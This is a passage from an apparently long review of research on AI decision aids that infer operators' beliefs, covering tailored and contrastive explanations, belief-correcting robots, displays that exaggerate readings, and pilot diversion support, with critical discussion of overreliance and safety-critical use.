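In a study by Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, each participant played a member of a team with 12 bombs to defuse. In every round the player saw the type of bomb, the distance to teammates and the time left, then chose to defuse the bomb alone or call for help. With the hardest bombs, working alone earned the team 10 points and calling earned 30. But calling took extra time, which increased with distance, and players had to learn from experience how long it took. A player who always called might run out of time before reaching the last bombs.

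The system contained two models. One was an expert policy, which software had learned by trial and error to earn as many points as possible over a whole game. The other was a Bayesian network of the individual player, in which an arrow from "time" to "choice", for example, means that the player takes the time left into account. The system works as follows:

1. It collects the player's recent choices and searches for the arrangement of arrows that fits them best.
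2. It uses this network to predict the player's next choice and calculates how confident the prediction is.
3. If the confidence exceeds a threshold and the predicted choice differs from the expert policy's, it gives advice. Otherwise it stays silent.
4. To choose an explanation, it changes one feature of the situation at a time until the expert policy would act differently. The fewer changes a feature needs, the more important it is. The message names the most important feature that the player seems to overlook.
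5. It adds the player's actual choice to its records. If the best arrangement of arrows has changed, it discards its old probabilities and estimates new ones from recent choices.

Suppose a hard bomb appears with little time left and the teammates far away. The player's network has an arrow only from the type of bomb, so it predicts a call for help, while the expert policy is to work alone. The policy would switch to calling with two more hours on the game's clock, or with the teammates five steps closer. Because two is a smaller change than five, time counts as more important, and the message recommends working alone because calling "may cost too much time". If the network already had an arrow from time, the message would mention distance instead. This ranking treats an hour and a step as equal changes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search relies on assumptions about how to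 weight the features.

They compared four groups:

| Group | When messages appeared | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | When a confident prediction differed from the expert policy | Recommended action and the most important factor the player overlooked |
| Expert policy only | At random, in 9.5 per cent of rounds, to match the full system | Recommended action and the factor most important to the policy |
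| Tips only | In response to the player's previous choice | General advice on strategy, with no recommended action |
| Control | Never | Nothing |

Of 247 people recruited, 214 provided valid data. They played three practice games and nine that counted. In the control group, the network predicted players' choices with 86.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best of four standard methods. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to personalisation, because the network kept learning from the player whose choices it was predicting.

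Players with the full system scored significantly higher than each of the other three groups. The effect was modest. Based on the published test statistics, the choice of system accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in players' scores.

Players followed the recommendation at once in 86.9 per cent of cases with the full system and 90.1 per cent with the expert policy only. Their later behaviour differed more between the two conditions. The player's network gained the arrow that the message had emphasised after 48.1 per cent of the full system's messages, compared with 22.7 per cent for the expert policy only. But the full system picked factors that were missing from the network, and a network based on few choices can miss a factor by chance, so some arrows would have appeared without any advice. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened in the control group.

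### Timing or content

Unlike the expert policy alone, the full system sent messages when the player seemed about to make a mistake, and it explained the factor that the player seemed to overlook. The experiment can't show whether the timing or the content of these messages raised the scores.

Timing alone could have produced the result. If players made a mistake in one round out of five, about 20 of 100 messages sent at random would arrive just before a mistake. If 70 of the full system's 100 messages did so, it would have three and a half times as many chances to prevent one, even with identical explanations or none. Comparison with the tips-only group doesn't rule this out, because that group's messages also differed in content and recommended no action.

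A cleaner experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of timing (predicted mistakes or random rounds) and explanation (the overlooked factor or the policy's most important one). Li and colleagues tested only two of these combinations. The ASIST agents in Minecraft also chose the timing and content of their messages together.

Other research suggests that timing matters. In a large experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), advice given only when it was likely to help led to significantly better decisions than fixed advice. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) examines an AI assistant that offers help unprompted. In that study, 16 participants described differences in timing, often because help had not come when they expected it. The researchers concluded that timing shaped people's experience as much as content did, though this evidence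 comes from participants' opinions rather than their performance.

If most of the benefit of tailored explanations came from their timing, a generic message just before a harmful action might work nearly as well, and the system wouldn't have to infer the operator's beliefs.

### Explaining why the other choice is worse

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) held the timing constant in their main comparison. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reasons one option is better than a particular alternative, called the *foil*. In this study, the foil was the choice a person would probably have made without help.

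Participants read descriptions of fictional people and picked the best of seven exercises for each. Natalie, for example, is 62, rarely exercises, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. The generic explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

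To generate these explanations, the researchers gave each exercise y a score for each person x:

score(x, y) = Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(x, y)

Each gᵢ measures how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and wᵢ is the weight of that respect. One set of weights came from an exercise scientist's choices and another from laypeople's. When the AI is right, its suggestion is the exercise with the highest expert score. The foil is the exercise with the highest lay score, leaving out the AI's suggestion. The system then compares the two exercises in each respect, using the expert's weights:

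difference = wᵢ · [gᵢ(x, suggestion) − gᵢ(x, foil)]

To illustrate with invented numbers, pilates might score 2 points higher than resistance training on flexibility, 0.4 lower on muscle and the same on everything else. The explanation then mentions only flexibility and muscle. GPT-4 put the result into sentences.

The prediction was for a typical user, so everyone in this group who saw Natalie's case got the same foil. It came from a lay model based on five choices by each of 20 people. Given two exercises, the model correctly predicted which one a person would prefer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also made fewer mistakes than the people it represented, agreeing with the expert model on 60 per cent of 50 new cases, while laypeople typically found the best exercise in about 30 per cent. Averaging had cancelled out many of the individual errors that a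 tailored explanation is supposed to address. When the lay and expert models agreed, the foil was the lay model's second choice, although the screen still presented it as many people's choice.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 71.4 per cent of the questions.

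| Group | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Generic explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, after deciding | 59% | 43% |

Participants who saw the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than those with generic explanations (p = 0.02), a gain of 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. But while they had help, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56 and 58 per cent, and both did worse than the AI would have done alone.

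The random foil is the best check on whether anticipating people's thinking made the difference. Both groups saw a second option and a short comparison, but only one saw an option that people would probably choose. The groups differed by 6 points, which was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09), so some of the benefit may have come from comparing the suggestion with any plausible alternative. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the fictional person's needs, and they expect foils predicted for each individual to work better.

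The group that stated its own choices first provides a partial test of that expectation, because the system didn't have to guess them. This group did not do significantly better than the group given generic explanations, and did not differ significantly from the group whose choices were predicted. But it also received its explanations after deciding rather than before, so timing and content both differed here too.

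For emergencies, the results on overreliance matter most, and contrastive explanations did not reduce it. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help chose correctly only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people with no AI. By design, the foil was also wrong whenever the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the AI is wrong and the predicted foil is right. In that case, the explanation would argue specifically against the right answer, which might increase overreliance.

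Contrastive explanations with a predicted foil also helped some people more than others. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to other views got 52 per cent right afterwards, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. If operators differ in the same way, those most attached to a wrong diagnosis may benefit least.

### Swapped toys in the fog

The third experiment gave participants a false belief about the situation itself. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Sally and Anne test to an online simulation. Participants saw a room with a teddy bear on one side and a ball on the other, and had to show that they knew where each toy was. Fog then covered the room and the researchers swapped the toys. The robot asked whether to pick up the left or right object first, so a participant who wanted the ball would send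 the robot to the teddy bear.

The robot's software uses Bayes' rule to infer jointly where the person thinks the toys are and which one they want first. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate the software on two examples in which the person wants the ball. In both, the robot finds the teddy bear, reports the swap and asks what to do. If the person sends it to the other side, the software infers that they now know where the ball is. If they tell it to pick up the toy in front of it, the software infers that they still hold the false belief. This is an attempt at the fourth step of the loop, checking whether the belief has changed. The second inference is doubtful, however, because the person may have decided to accept the teddy bear. The examples show that the software behaves as intended, but they don't measure how often it identifies real people's beliefs correctly.

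The main experiment analysed 110 of the 164 people recruited and randomly gave each of them one of four robots:

- The first robot went where the participant had sent it, reported the swap and asked whether to continue or go to the other toy.
- The second reported the swap but picked up the toy without asking.
- The third went to the chosen side and announced that it was picking up the object the participant had suggested.
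- The fourth ignored the participant's choice and announced only that it was picking up the object.

Participants then rated how well they had understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it had behaved as they expected. These ratings were combined into a transparency score, which was significantly higher for the two robots that reported the swap than for the two that didn't. Asking the participant what to do next made no significant difference. The statistics contain at least one misprint, since three comparisons have the same test value but different levels of significance.

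The researchers had predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most, but this did not happen. The only significant difference in trust was between the second robot and the fourth.

Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a robot that considers people's beliefs and desires mitigates false beliefs. But they didn't ask participants afterwards where the toys were, so they didn't directly measure whether any belief changed. They also compared robots that mentioned the swap with robots that didn't, rather than comparing tailored with generic explanations. A robot with no user model that always announced changes in the room would have given the same message as the robots that mentioned the swap.

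In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in robots, including the toy experiment, and found that none had examined whether the explanations matched the robot's actual reasoning. The researchers in the toy experiment had scripted the sentences for each condition, so the report of the swap, though true, would have been just as convincing from a robot whose software had inferred nothing.

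### What the three systems inferred

| Study | What the system estimated | Individual or typical user | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which factors the player considers, and the next choice | Individual | Game score |
| Buçinca and colleagues | The exercise a layperson would choose | Typical user | Accuracy with help and afterwards |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Where the person thinks the toys are, and which they want first | Individual, though the experiment gave everyone the same false belief | Ratings of the robot |

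Only the robot's software represented a false belief about the current situation, and that experiment had the weakest measure of success. The bomb players could see the facts on the screen but might weigh them badly. At Three Mile Island, a network like the one in that experiment might have detected that the crew was basing its decisions about injection on the water level and ignoring the pressure. But it would have needed a series of similar decisions to learn from, and the crew cut back the injection within minutes. A training simulator could supply such a series.

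Buçinca and colleagues' method needs no data on the individual operator, so it suits rare emergencies. Designers could ask many operators in advance how they would diagnose a set of instrument readings, then prepare an explanation that addresses the most common mistake. The crews at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse made the same wrong diagnosis, so a model of the typical user might have applied to both crews.

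### Later results on contrastive explanations

No direct replication of Buçinca and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The nearest later study, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of the systems' actions, another read shorter contrastive ones and a third read none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings for the drone of 3.67 and 3.17 out of 5, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

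The choice of foil may explain why participants preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full ones in others. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Participants who hadn't thought of tossing it might have wondered why the robot turned it at that moment, but the contrastive explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready.

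*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied how people work out which alternative a questioner has in mind. Two hundred people read short stories. Some said what the person asking "why?" had meant, while others predicted what would happen next or, knowing the outcome, judged what could have happened instead. The alternatives attributed to the questioner correlated much more strongly with the judgements made knowing the outcome (r = 0.82) than with the predictions (r = 0.58). The lay model in the exercise study predicted what people would choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. Seeing the suggestion may change which alternative they wonder about, so even an accurate prediction of their first choice could miss their question.

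*TARS* (2026) tested an assistant that uses theory of mind to adapt its explanations of computer code to the programmer. People finished in 224 seconds on average with it and 304 with no assistant, and their answers scored almost the same. The study didn't test a generic assistant, which might have saved as much time.

Tailoring the format of explanations has had some success. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a system adapted the format for each person based on both what they preferred and what helped them perform well. People followed inappropriate advice less often than when the system considered only their preferences or didn't personalise at all. The result is encouraging for reducing overreliance, but the system adapted to how people handled different formats, not to what they believed about the situation.

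### From volunteers to trained operators

Experiments with laypeople on simple tasks can show whether a mechanism is possible, such as whether a comparison with a likely mistake teaches more than a list of reasons. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to operators. The bomb players knew three facts about each round and had two options, and the exercise task had a correct answer for each case. An operator may be choosing among faults nobody has listed, and may know things about the plant that the system doesn't.

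Training also changes how people respond to advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged tutors' responses to students with the help of GPT-4 models. Experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions, while people without tutoring experience followed the AI more consistently and gained more from it. Explanations in prose made people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice. The bomb players followed almost nine recommendations in ten. If operators resemble the experienced tutors, they would reject more advice than the bomb players did, so a tailored explanation might make more difference. But operators would also have better reasons to disagree, and they would sometimes be right.

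Designers also cannot assume that people will read a well-chosen explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's suggestions and explanations, but the vast majority did not read every explanation in detail. They spent only about half as long on explanations when the AI agreed with them. An operator who disagrees with the system's diagnosis may look at the explanation for longer, if there is time. None of the three main experiments tested this under time pressure. The clock in the bomb game counted simulated hours, and people choosing exercises could spend up to two and a half minutes on each answer before being excluded.

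The clearest benefit in the three experiments was that participants made better unaided decisions afterwards, which may be more useful in training than in an emergency. Operators in a simulator have time to compare their diagnosis with another, and instructors can check whether they have learned from the comparison. Buçinca and colleagues tested their participants immediately after the lesson, whereas an operator might need to apply it years later.

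## Assisted perception: changing the display to correct a belief

Written explanations take time to read, and people often skip them. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) tried to correct people's beliefs by changing the display. Their method, *assistive state estimation*, relies on the assumption that people misread what they see in a consistent way that software can learn. Kolb and colleagues, by contrast, later tested their household robot on the assumption that people perceive objects exactly as the robot does. In the 2020 experiments, the software inferred the 12 participants' beliefs from their actions, and the participants sometimes had only seconds to act. But they were playing games rather than operating a plant, and their false beliefs were about a position or an angle rather than the cause of a fault.

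### Matching one belief to another

At each moment the assistant estimates the true state from its sensor data. It then predicts what the user would believe after seeing each possible display, and shows the one that would bring the user's belief closest to its own. It measures the distance between the two beliefs with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b(s) · log [b(s) / b̂(s)]

Here b(s) is the probability the assistant assigns to state s, and b̂(s) is its estimate of the probability the user will assign to s after seeing the display. The divergence is zero when the two beliefs are identical and large when the user almost rules out a state to which the assistant assigns a high probability.

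In the cooling example, an accurate temperature reading raised the engineer's belief in pump failure from 10 to 47 per cent. If the assistant puts pump failure at 90 per cent, the divergence between their beliefs after that reading is 0.42. An exaggerated reading that brought the engineer to 88 per cent would reduce the divergence to 0.002, while an extreme one that brought them to 99 per cent would reduce it only to 0.14. The assistant would therefore choose the moderate exaggeration. The formula compares the engineer's belief with the assistant's, not with the facts, so if the pump is sound, the same display makes the engineer's belief less accurate.

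Unlike Vista's formulas, this one includes no actions or utilities. The assistant leaves the decision to the user, so it doesn't need information about their goals.

### Learning from past mistakes

To predict the user's belief, the assistant needs a model of how that person misreads the display, which it describes with one or more numbers, θ. After each attempt at a task, it asks what the person was trying to do and works out how a nearly ideal player would have acted in each state. It then looks for the θ that makes the person's actual actions most probable:

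P(a | θ) = Σ π(a | s) · b_θ(s)

The term π(a | s) is the probability that the nearly ideal player would take action a in state s, and b_θ(s) is the belief that the display would have produced in someone with bias θ. If a player who hears that a bathtub is ahead keeps wandering as if they had heard nothing, the best explanation is that they don't know where the bathtub is.

Like other inferences from behaviour back to belief, this one can mistake a slip or a poor strategy for a misreading of the display.

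### Four tasks

| Task | Difficulty | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Only one new row of pixels at a time | The most informative row | 74.2 per cent correct, against 71.7 with rows in random order (p < 0.01) |
| Driving a simulated car | The picture repeatedly froze for a quarter of a second | A prediction of the current picture | Higher game score (p < 0.001) |
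| Finding the way on a grid | Messages named one nearby object, which might be missing from the player's map | Objects that were on the map and in only one place | Reached the goal faster (p < 0.01) |
| Keeping a lunar lander level | Slight tilts were hard to judge | An exaggerated tilt | Smaller average tilt (p < 0.05) |

In the digit and grid tasks, the assistant only selected true information, as Vista did, but in the driving and lander tasks it replaced the sensor readings.

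For the digit and driving tasks, Reddy and colleagues specified the user's bias in advance. In the grid task, the assistant had to learn it. A third of the 78 objects were missing from the players' maps, and a version of the assistant that assumed players knew every object kept mentioning the missing ones. Players rated its guidance 5.50 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 6.00 for no assistance and 6.92 for the version that had learned which objects they ignored. But the researchers gave every player the same bias, and they pooled the players' data because one person's was too noisy. The task therefore doesn't show that the method can discover an individual's bias from a few mistakes.

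In the driving task, the assistant also made the delay easier to overlook, which matters for emergencies. With the predicted picture, players agreed more that they could keep the car on the road (3.75 out of seven, up from 1.67). But they agreed much less that the picture was sometimes delayed (4.25, down from 6.83), although the delay hadn't changed. In tests with simulated drivers, the assistant's predictions became less accurate as the delay grew.

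Reddy and colleagues measured beliefs directly only in simulated users. In a virtual house, the assistant raised the probability that these users typically gave to their true location from about 18 to 49 per cent. The researchers had told the assistant exactly how the simulated users reasoned, so the result shows that the calculation works when the user model is right.

### The exaggerated tilt

In the lander game, players fire a left or right thruster to keep a spacecraft level for the few seconds before it touches down. The researchers blended the lander's body into the background, so players had to rely on a separate tilt indicator. The assistant could turn this indicator to any angle. It modelled each player's belief as:

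believed angle = −180° + 360° · σ(θ₀ + θ₁ · shown angle)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Once the assistant has estimated θ₀ and θ₁, it runs the formula backwards to find which angle to show. For a player who perceives slight tilts as half their real size, it would show a 10-degree tilt as 20 degrees.

Each player made ten attempts with an accurate indicator and ten with an adjusted one. The assistant inferred that players underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt on the display by a different amount for each player. With the adjusted indicator, players kept the lander more level and found it easier to tell when it was tilted (6.33 out of seven, up from 5.67). They did not feel significantly better able to straighten it before it tilted out of control (4.58 against 4.42). Reddy and colleagues analysed the tilt during the descent, not how many landings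 were safe.

Everyone played without help first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance was roughly constant over the first ten attempts and improved sharply when the assistance began. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

It is harder to tell whether the players' beliefs became more accurate. Doubling the angle makes a tilt of two degrees look like four, so players can notice it sooner even if they already judge angles accurately. A magnified scale labelled "×2" might have worked equally well. The assistant's ideal player also chooses a thruster by which way the lander leans, not how far, so it is unclear how players' choices could reveal how much tilt they perceived. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. They also didn't test the same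 exaggeration on every player, which would have shown whether adjusting it for each player helped.

### A false reading that produces a true belief

Suppose, though, that the exaggerated indicator did correct the players' beliefs. The argument for using such displays is that an instrument exists to inform its reader, so an accurate instrument has failed if it shows a pilot 10 degrees and the pilot believes 5. At Three Mile Island, an accurate level gauge misled the crew. A gauge adjusted to show a low level would probably have led them to keep injecting water, and it would not have given them anything more to read among a hundred alarms.

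In the same example, the adjusted gauge would have given the crew a more accurate belief about the amount of water, but it would also have hidden the evidence of where the water was going. The supervisor at Davis-Besse found the leak by reading the true level together with the pressure. Assistive state estimation can correct only the beliefs its designers include in the model, but an operator may use the same reading to answer other questions.

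Operators check instruments against each other, which could have exposed the faulty one on Copa flight 201. An indicator designed to exaggerate tilt would disagree with an accurate backup even when it was working correctly, so pilots could no longer treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two pilots with different biases would also need different readings from the same instrument.

Errors are hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose the aircraft is tilted by 10 degrees, and the assistant doubles the angle it displays because it assumes the pilot perceives half of what the instrument shows. If that assumption is right but the assistant estimates the tilt at 15 degrees, it shows 30 and the pilot believes 15. If its estimate is right but the pilot has no such bias, it shows 20 and the pilot believes 20. In both cases the pilot sees only a plausible angle. A person's bias can also reverse.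 According to *Vibrotactile Feedback Improves Manual Control of Tilt After Spaceflight*, astronauts overestimated tilt just after short missions, so an assistant that had learned before launch to exaggerate tilt could make their error worse during the return.

Designers could tell operators about the adjustment. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) analyse assistants that share a person's goals but withhold some of what the person could see. They prove that people who know the assistant's rule for withholding can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. A doubled angle is a simpler case, because someone who knows about the doubling loses no information. But disclosure can undo the correction. A pilot who perceives a displayed 20 degrees as 10, and then halves it to allow for the doubling, is back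 at 5. Reddy and colleagues assume that people keep forming beliefs in the same way once the assistance starts, and say that in practice any adaptation tends to help.

Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can send unlimited messages, it never needs to withhold anything to pass on what it knows. They add that real messages take time and effort, and that people may misunderstand them. This leaves some room for altered displays in an emergency, when time is shortest, but mistakes are also most dangerous then.

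An older example of the problem is aviation's *quickened display*, which replaces an aircraft's actual state with a signal based on how fast that state is changing. This makes a sluggish aircraft easier to steer. Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, warns that a pilot swerving to avoid a mountain may see the marker reach the right place and think the manoeuvre is complete before the aircraft has caught up. Eighteen participants tried to follow a moving target with a quickened display, an ordinary one or a display that combined the two. The quickened and combined displays were best after two minutes, but after ten the combined display was best and the quickened one worst. Showing the true angle beside the exaggerated one would similarly let a pilot check it, but would make the screen more crowded.

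Training might remove the bias instead. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) describes a robot arm designed to teach people how it moves, so that they could control it better from a distance. The researchers could not observe what participants believed about the arm, the same difficulty Reddy and colleagues faced with their own participants.

### Highlighting real objects

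An assistant can also draw attention to true information without altering it. In *MIRROR*, Chen, Fong and Soh (2022) had 21 people from a university drive a simulated car through dense fog. Their assistant could announce other cars aloud or draw boxes around them. It predicted how the driver would act with and without each message, and chose messages that improved the predicted driving enough to justify the interruption. Drivers had significantly fewer collisions with it than with an assistant that used a simpler model of the driver.

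The same drivers tried a version that used the objective of assistive state estimation, which is to bring the driver's belief as close as possible to the assistant's. It communicated more than five times as much, but people did not drive significantly better. For example, it repeatedly told them that there was no car behind them, because this brought their belief closer to the assistant's even when it made no difference to their decisions. Most participants preferred the assistant that communicated less, though one said the other version made them feel "annoyed and safe at the same time". The result is evidence against correcting every false belief, at least when the assistant knows what the person is trying to do.

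People can still check the scene when a display highlights part of it, but they don't always do so. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) cites a study in which people wearing augmented-reality headsets often failed to notice that an arrow pointed the wrong way. In other studies, realistic displays held people's attention so strongly that they missed events elsewhere.

### Disoriented pilots

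Nobody seems to have tested assistive state estimation with trained operators or in an emergency. The closest work with pilots concerns *spatial disorientation*, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. In a long, steady turn, for instance, the inner ear gradually stops signalling rotation, so the pilot may feel as if the aircraft is flying straight.

*On Line and Off-Line Tools for Preventing and Analyzing Vestibular Spatial Disorientation* (Wickens, Small and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that calculates this false sensation from the aircraft's movements. In a simulator, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with how strongly people felt the illusion at different speeds and durations of rotation. When the system infers that a pilot is disoriented, it adds a cue for the correct control movement and leaves the instruments unchanged. It shows an icon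 first, then uses a voice or vibrations if the icon fails. Trained pilots recovered from unusual positions faster with the icon, and voice and vibration worked better still when the simulated aircraft was upside down.

These experiments tested the model and the cues separately. Wickens and colleagues had not yet tested whether the complete system could detect a disoriented pilot and correct the error in flight. The model also ignores vision because Small, Keller and colleagues (2006) knew of no way to quantify how far sight overrides the inner ear, as they explain in *Multisensory Integration for Pilot Spatial Orientation*. A pilot who can see the horizon might therefore get a false alarm. Measuring the pilot's body doesn't yet solve this problem. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* concludes that physiological signals are worth studying but cannot directly show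 what a pilot perceives.

Pilots' accounts are a further reason not to alter the instruments. Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026) interviewed 13 pilots for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*. The pilots estimated that disorientation typically goes unnoticed for 1 to 15 seconds. Once they suspect it, they check the instruments by habit, work out what the aircraft is doing, and only then move the controls. An attitude indicator that exaggerated the tilt would interfere with the check they rely on to recover. The pilots would accept a system that detected disorientation if it was reliable and protected their data.

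## Advice under time pressure: airline pilots and laboratory puzzles

Tailored explanations and adjusted displays both depend on an estimate of what the operator believes. An assistant does not need this estimate if it gives operators useful information before anything goes wrong and leaves the reasoning to them. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with ordinary AI recommendations, using 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. One of the simulated emergencies was very urgent, but the pilots always knew what had gone wrong, and the system neither inferred their beliefs nor tailored anything to them. Two laboratory experiments with logic puzzles measured the effect of a time limit more precisely, though the participants were online volunteers with little at stake.

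### Three diversions

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. Each pilot in the study flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet showing a table of nearby airports. For each airport it gave the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
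|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No table | Plain table |
| Recommendations | No table | Table ranked by the AI, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems marked in colour | The same table, with the marks adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | As with continuous support | As with recommendations |

The marks drew attention to conditions such as a wet runway. A crosswind of 16 knots might go unmarked in normal flight but be marked after an engine failure, when it could be dangerous. The recommendations came from a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand.

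Every pilot faced the same three emergencies:

1. An engine fails as the aircraft climbs out of Geneva on its way to London. The AI recommends Paris Charles de Gaulle, which is a good choice.
2. A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The AI recommends Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four other pilots who helped to plan the study had said they would prefer Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife.
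3. A power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before the aircraft is due to land there. The AI recommends Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg are also heading for Hanover, which is running out of room, and the AI takes no account of traffic.

### What the pilots chose

Thirty pilots chose Charles de Gaulle in the first emergency and 31 chose Casablanca in the second. Nearly everyone without AI support made the same choices, so Zhang and colleagues could detect overreliance only in the Hamburg closure. One of the eight baseline pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six who had recommendations, four who had continuous support and three who had both.

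Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the baseline group (p = 0.02). The published tests don't compare the AI versions with each other. Using the same test to compare six pilots out of eight with three out of eight gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the study doesn't establish that continuous support protects pilots from a poor recommendation.

The pilots who had only continuous support received no recommendation, but the system's colours seem to have influenced them. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. One pilot considered the runway acceptable but still looked at Hanover, because with red "it doesn't look so good".

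The Hamburg closure was also the least urgent of the three emergencies, so the study measured overreliance in pilots who had time to think. It doesn't show how much they would have overrelied in a hurry.

### How long the pilots took

After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than at baseline (not significant, p = 0.066), 99 seconds sooner with continuous support and 119 seconds sooner with both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073), while baseline pilots were about as fast as those with only one kind of support. Decision times did not differ significantly after the airport closure.

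Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, because they had to check the recommendations. One pilot in the baseline group predicted this, saying that with a recommendation "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

Many pilots with continuous support already had a plan when the passenger fell ill. Six of the eight who also got a recommendation from the AI used it to confirm their own idea. Zhang and colleagues call this *forward reasoning*, from the situation to a decision. Pilots who got only recommendations more often reasoned backward, starting from the AI's recommendation and looking for objections to it.

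Preparation helped less when events interrupted it or when the pilots had prepared for a different problem. After the engine failed, they spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had moved. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, which wasn't what they needed. Many accidents involve both a long interruption and an unexpected problem.

The researchers timed each decision from the moment the pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, so the times exclude preparation. This is the relevant time in an emergency, but continuous support also takes some of the pilots' attention on every flight where nothing goes wrong.

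### Leaving beliefs unmodelled

Unlike cockpit assistants that infer pilots' intentions, continuous support works the same way whichever airport the pilot has in mind. It can't misjudge the pilot's beliefs because it doesn't estimate them. It also starts earlier, so it may help the operator form a true belief, whereas a system that corrects false beliefs has to wait until the operator has formed one.

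The pilots' comments support this approach. Thirty of the 32 said the main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information. One explained that working through a decision properly can take hours, but "you only have fuel for half an hour". Seventeen liked the recommendations or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Seventeen asked what the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. This fits the criticism that explainable AI explains the model when operators want to know about the situation.

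Some pilots suggested that the system should hold back its recommendation until they had made up their own minds. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet at first so that the first officer can point out the captain's mistakes. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores a related design in which the AI builds on reasons users have stated. Such a system responds to people's beliefs, but it learns them by asking.

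### Weighing hypotheses

Miller's "evaluative AI" gives operators evidence for and against their own hypotheses, and it doesn't need a model of their beliefs either. Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts think. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

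The version of evaluative AI that Le and colleagues tested uses the *weight of evidence*:

weight(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The weight is positive if observation x supports hypothesis h, negative if x counts against it and zero if x makes no difference. If the observations are independent, their weights can be added together.

The invented probabilities for the Three Mile Island crew show what such a display might have contained. Using natural logarithms, the rising water level has a weight of log(0.9/0.02) = 3.8 in favour of "overfull", and the falling pressure has a weight of log(0.2/0.95) = −1.6. They add up to about 2.2, which corresponds to the crew's 90 per cent confidence. In a system with an accurate model of a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the level would have a weight of log(0.9/0.9) = 0. Without any estimate of the crew's beliefs, the display would show that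 the reading they trusted most did not help distinguish between the explanations.

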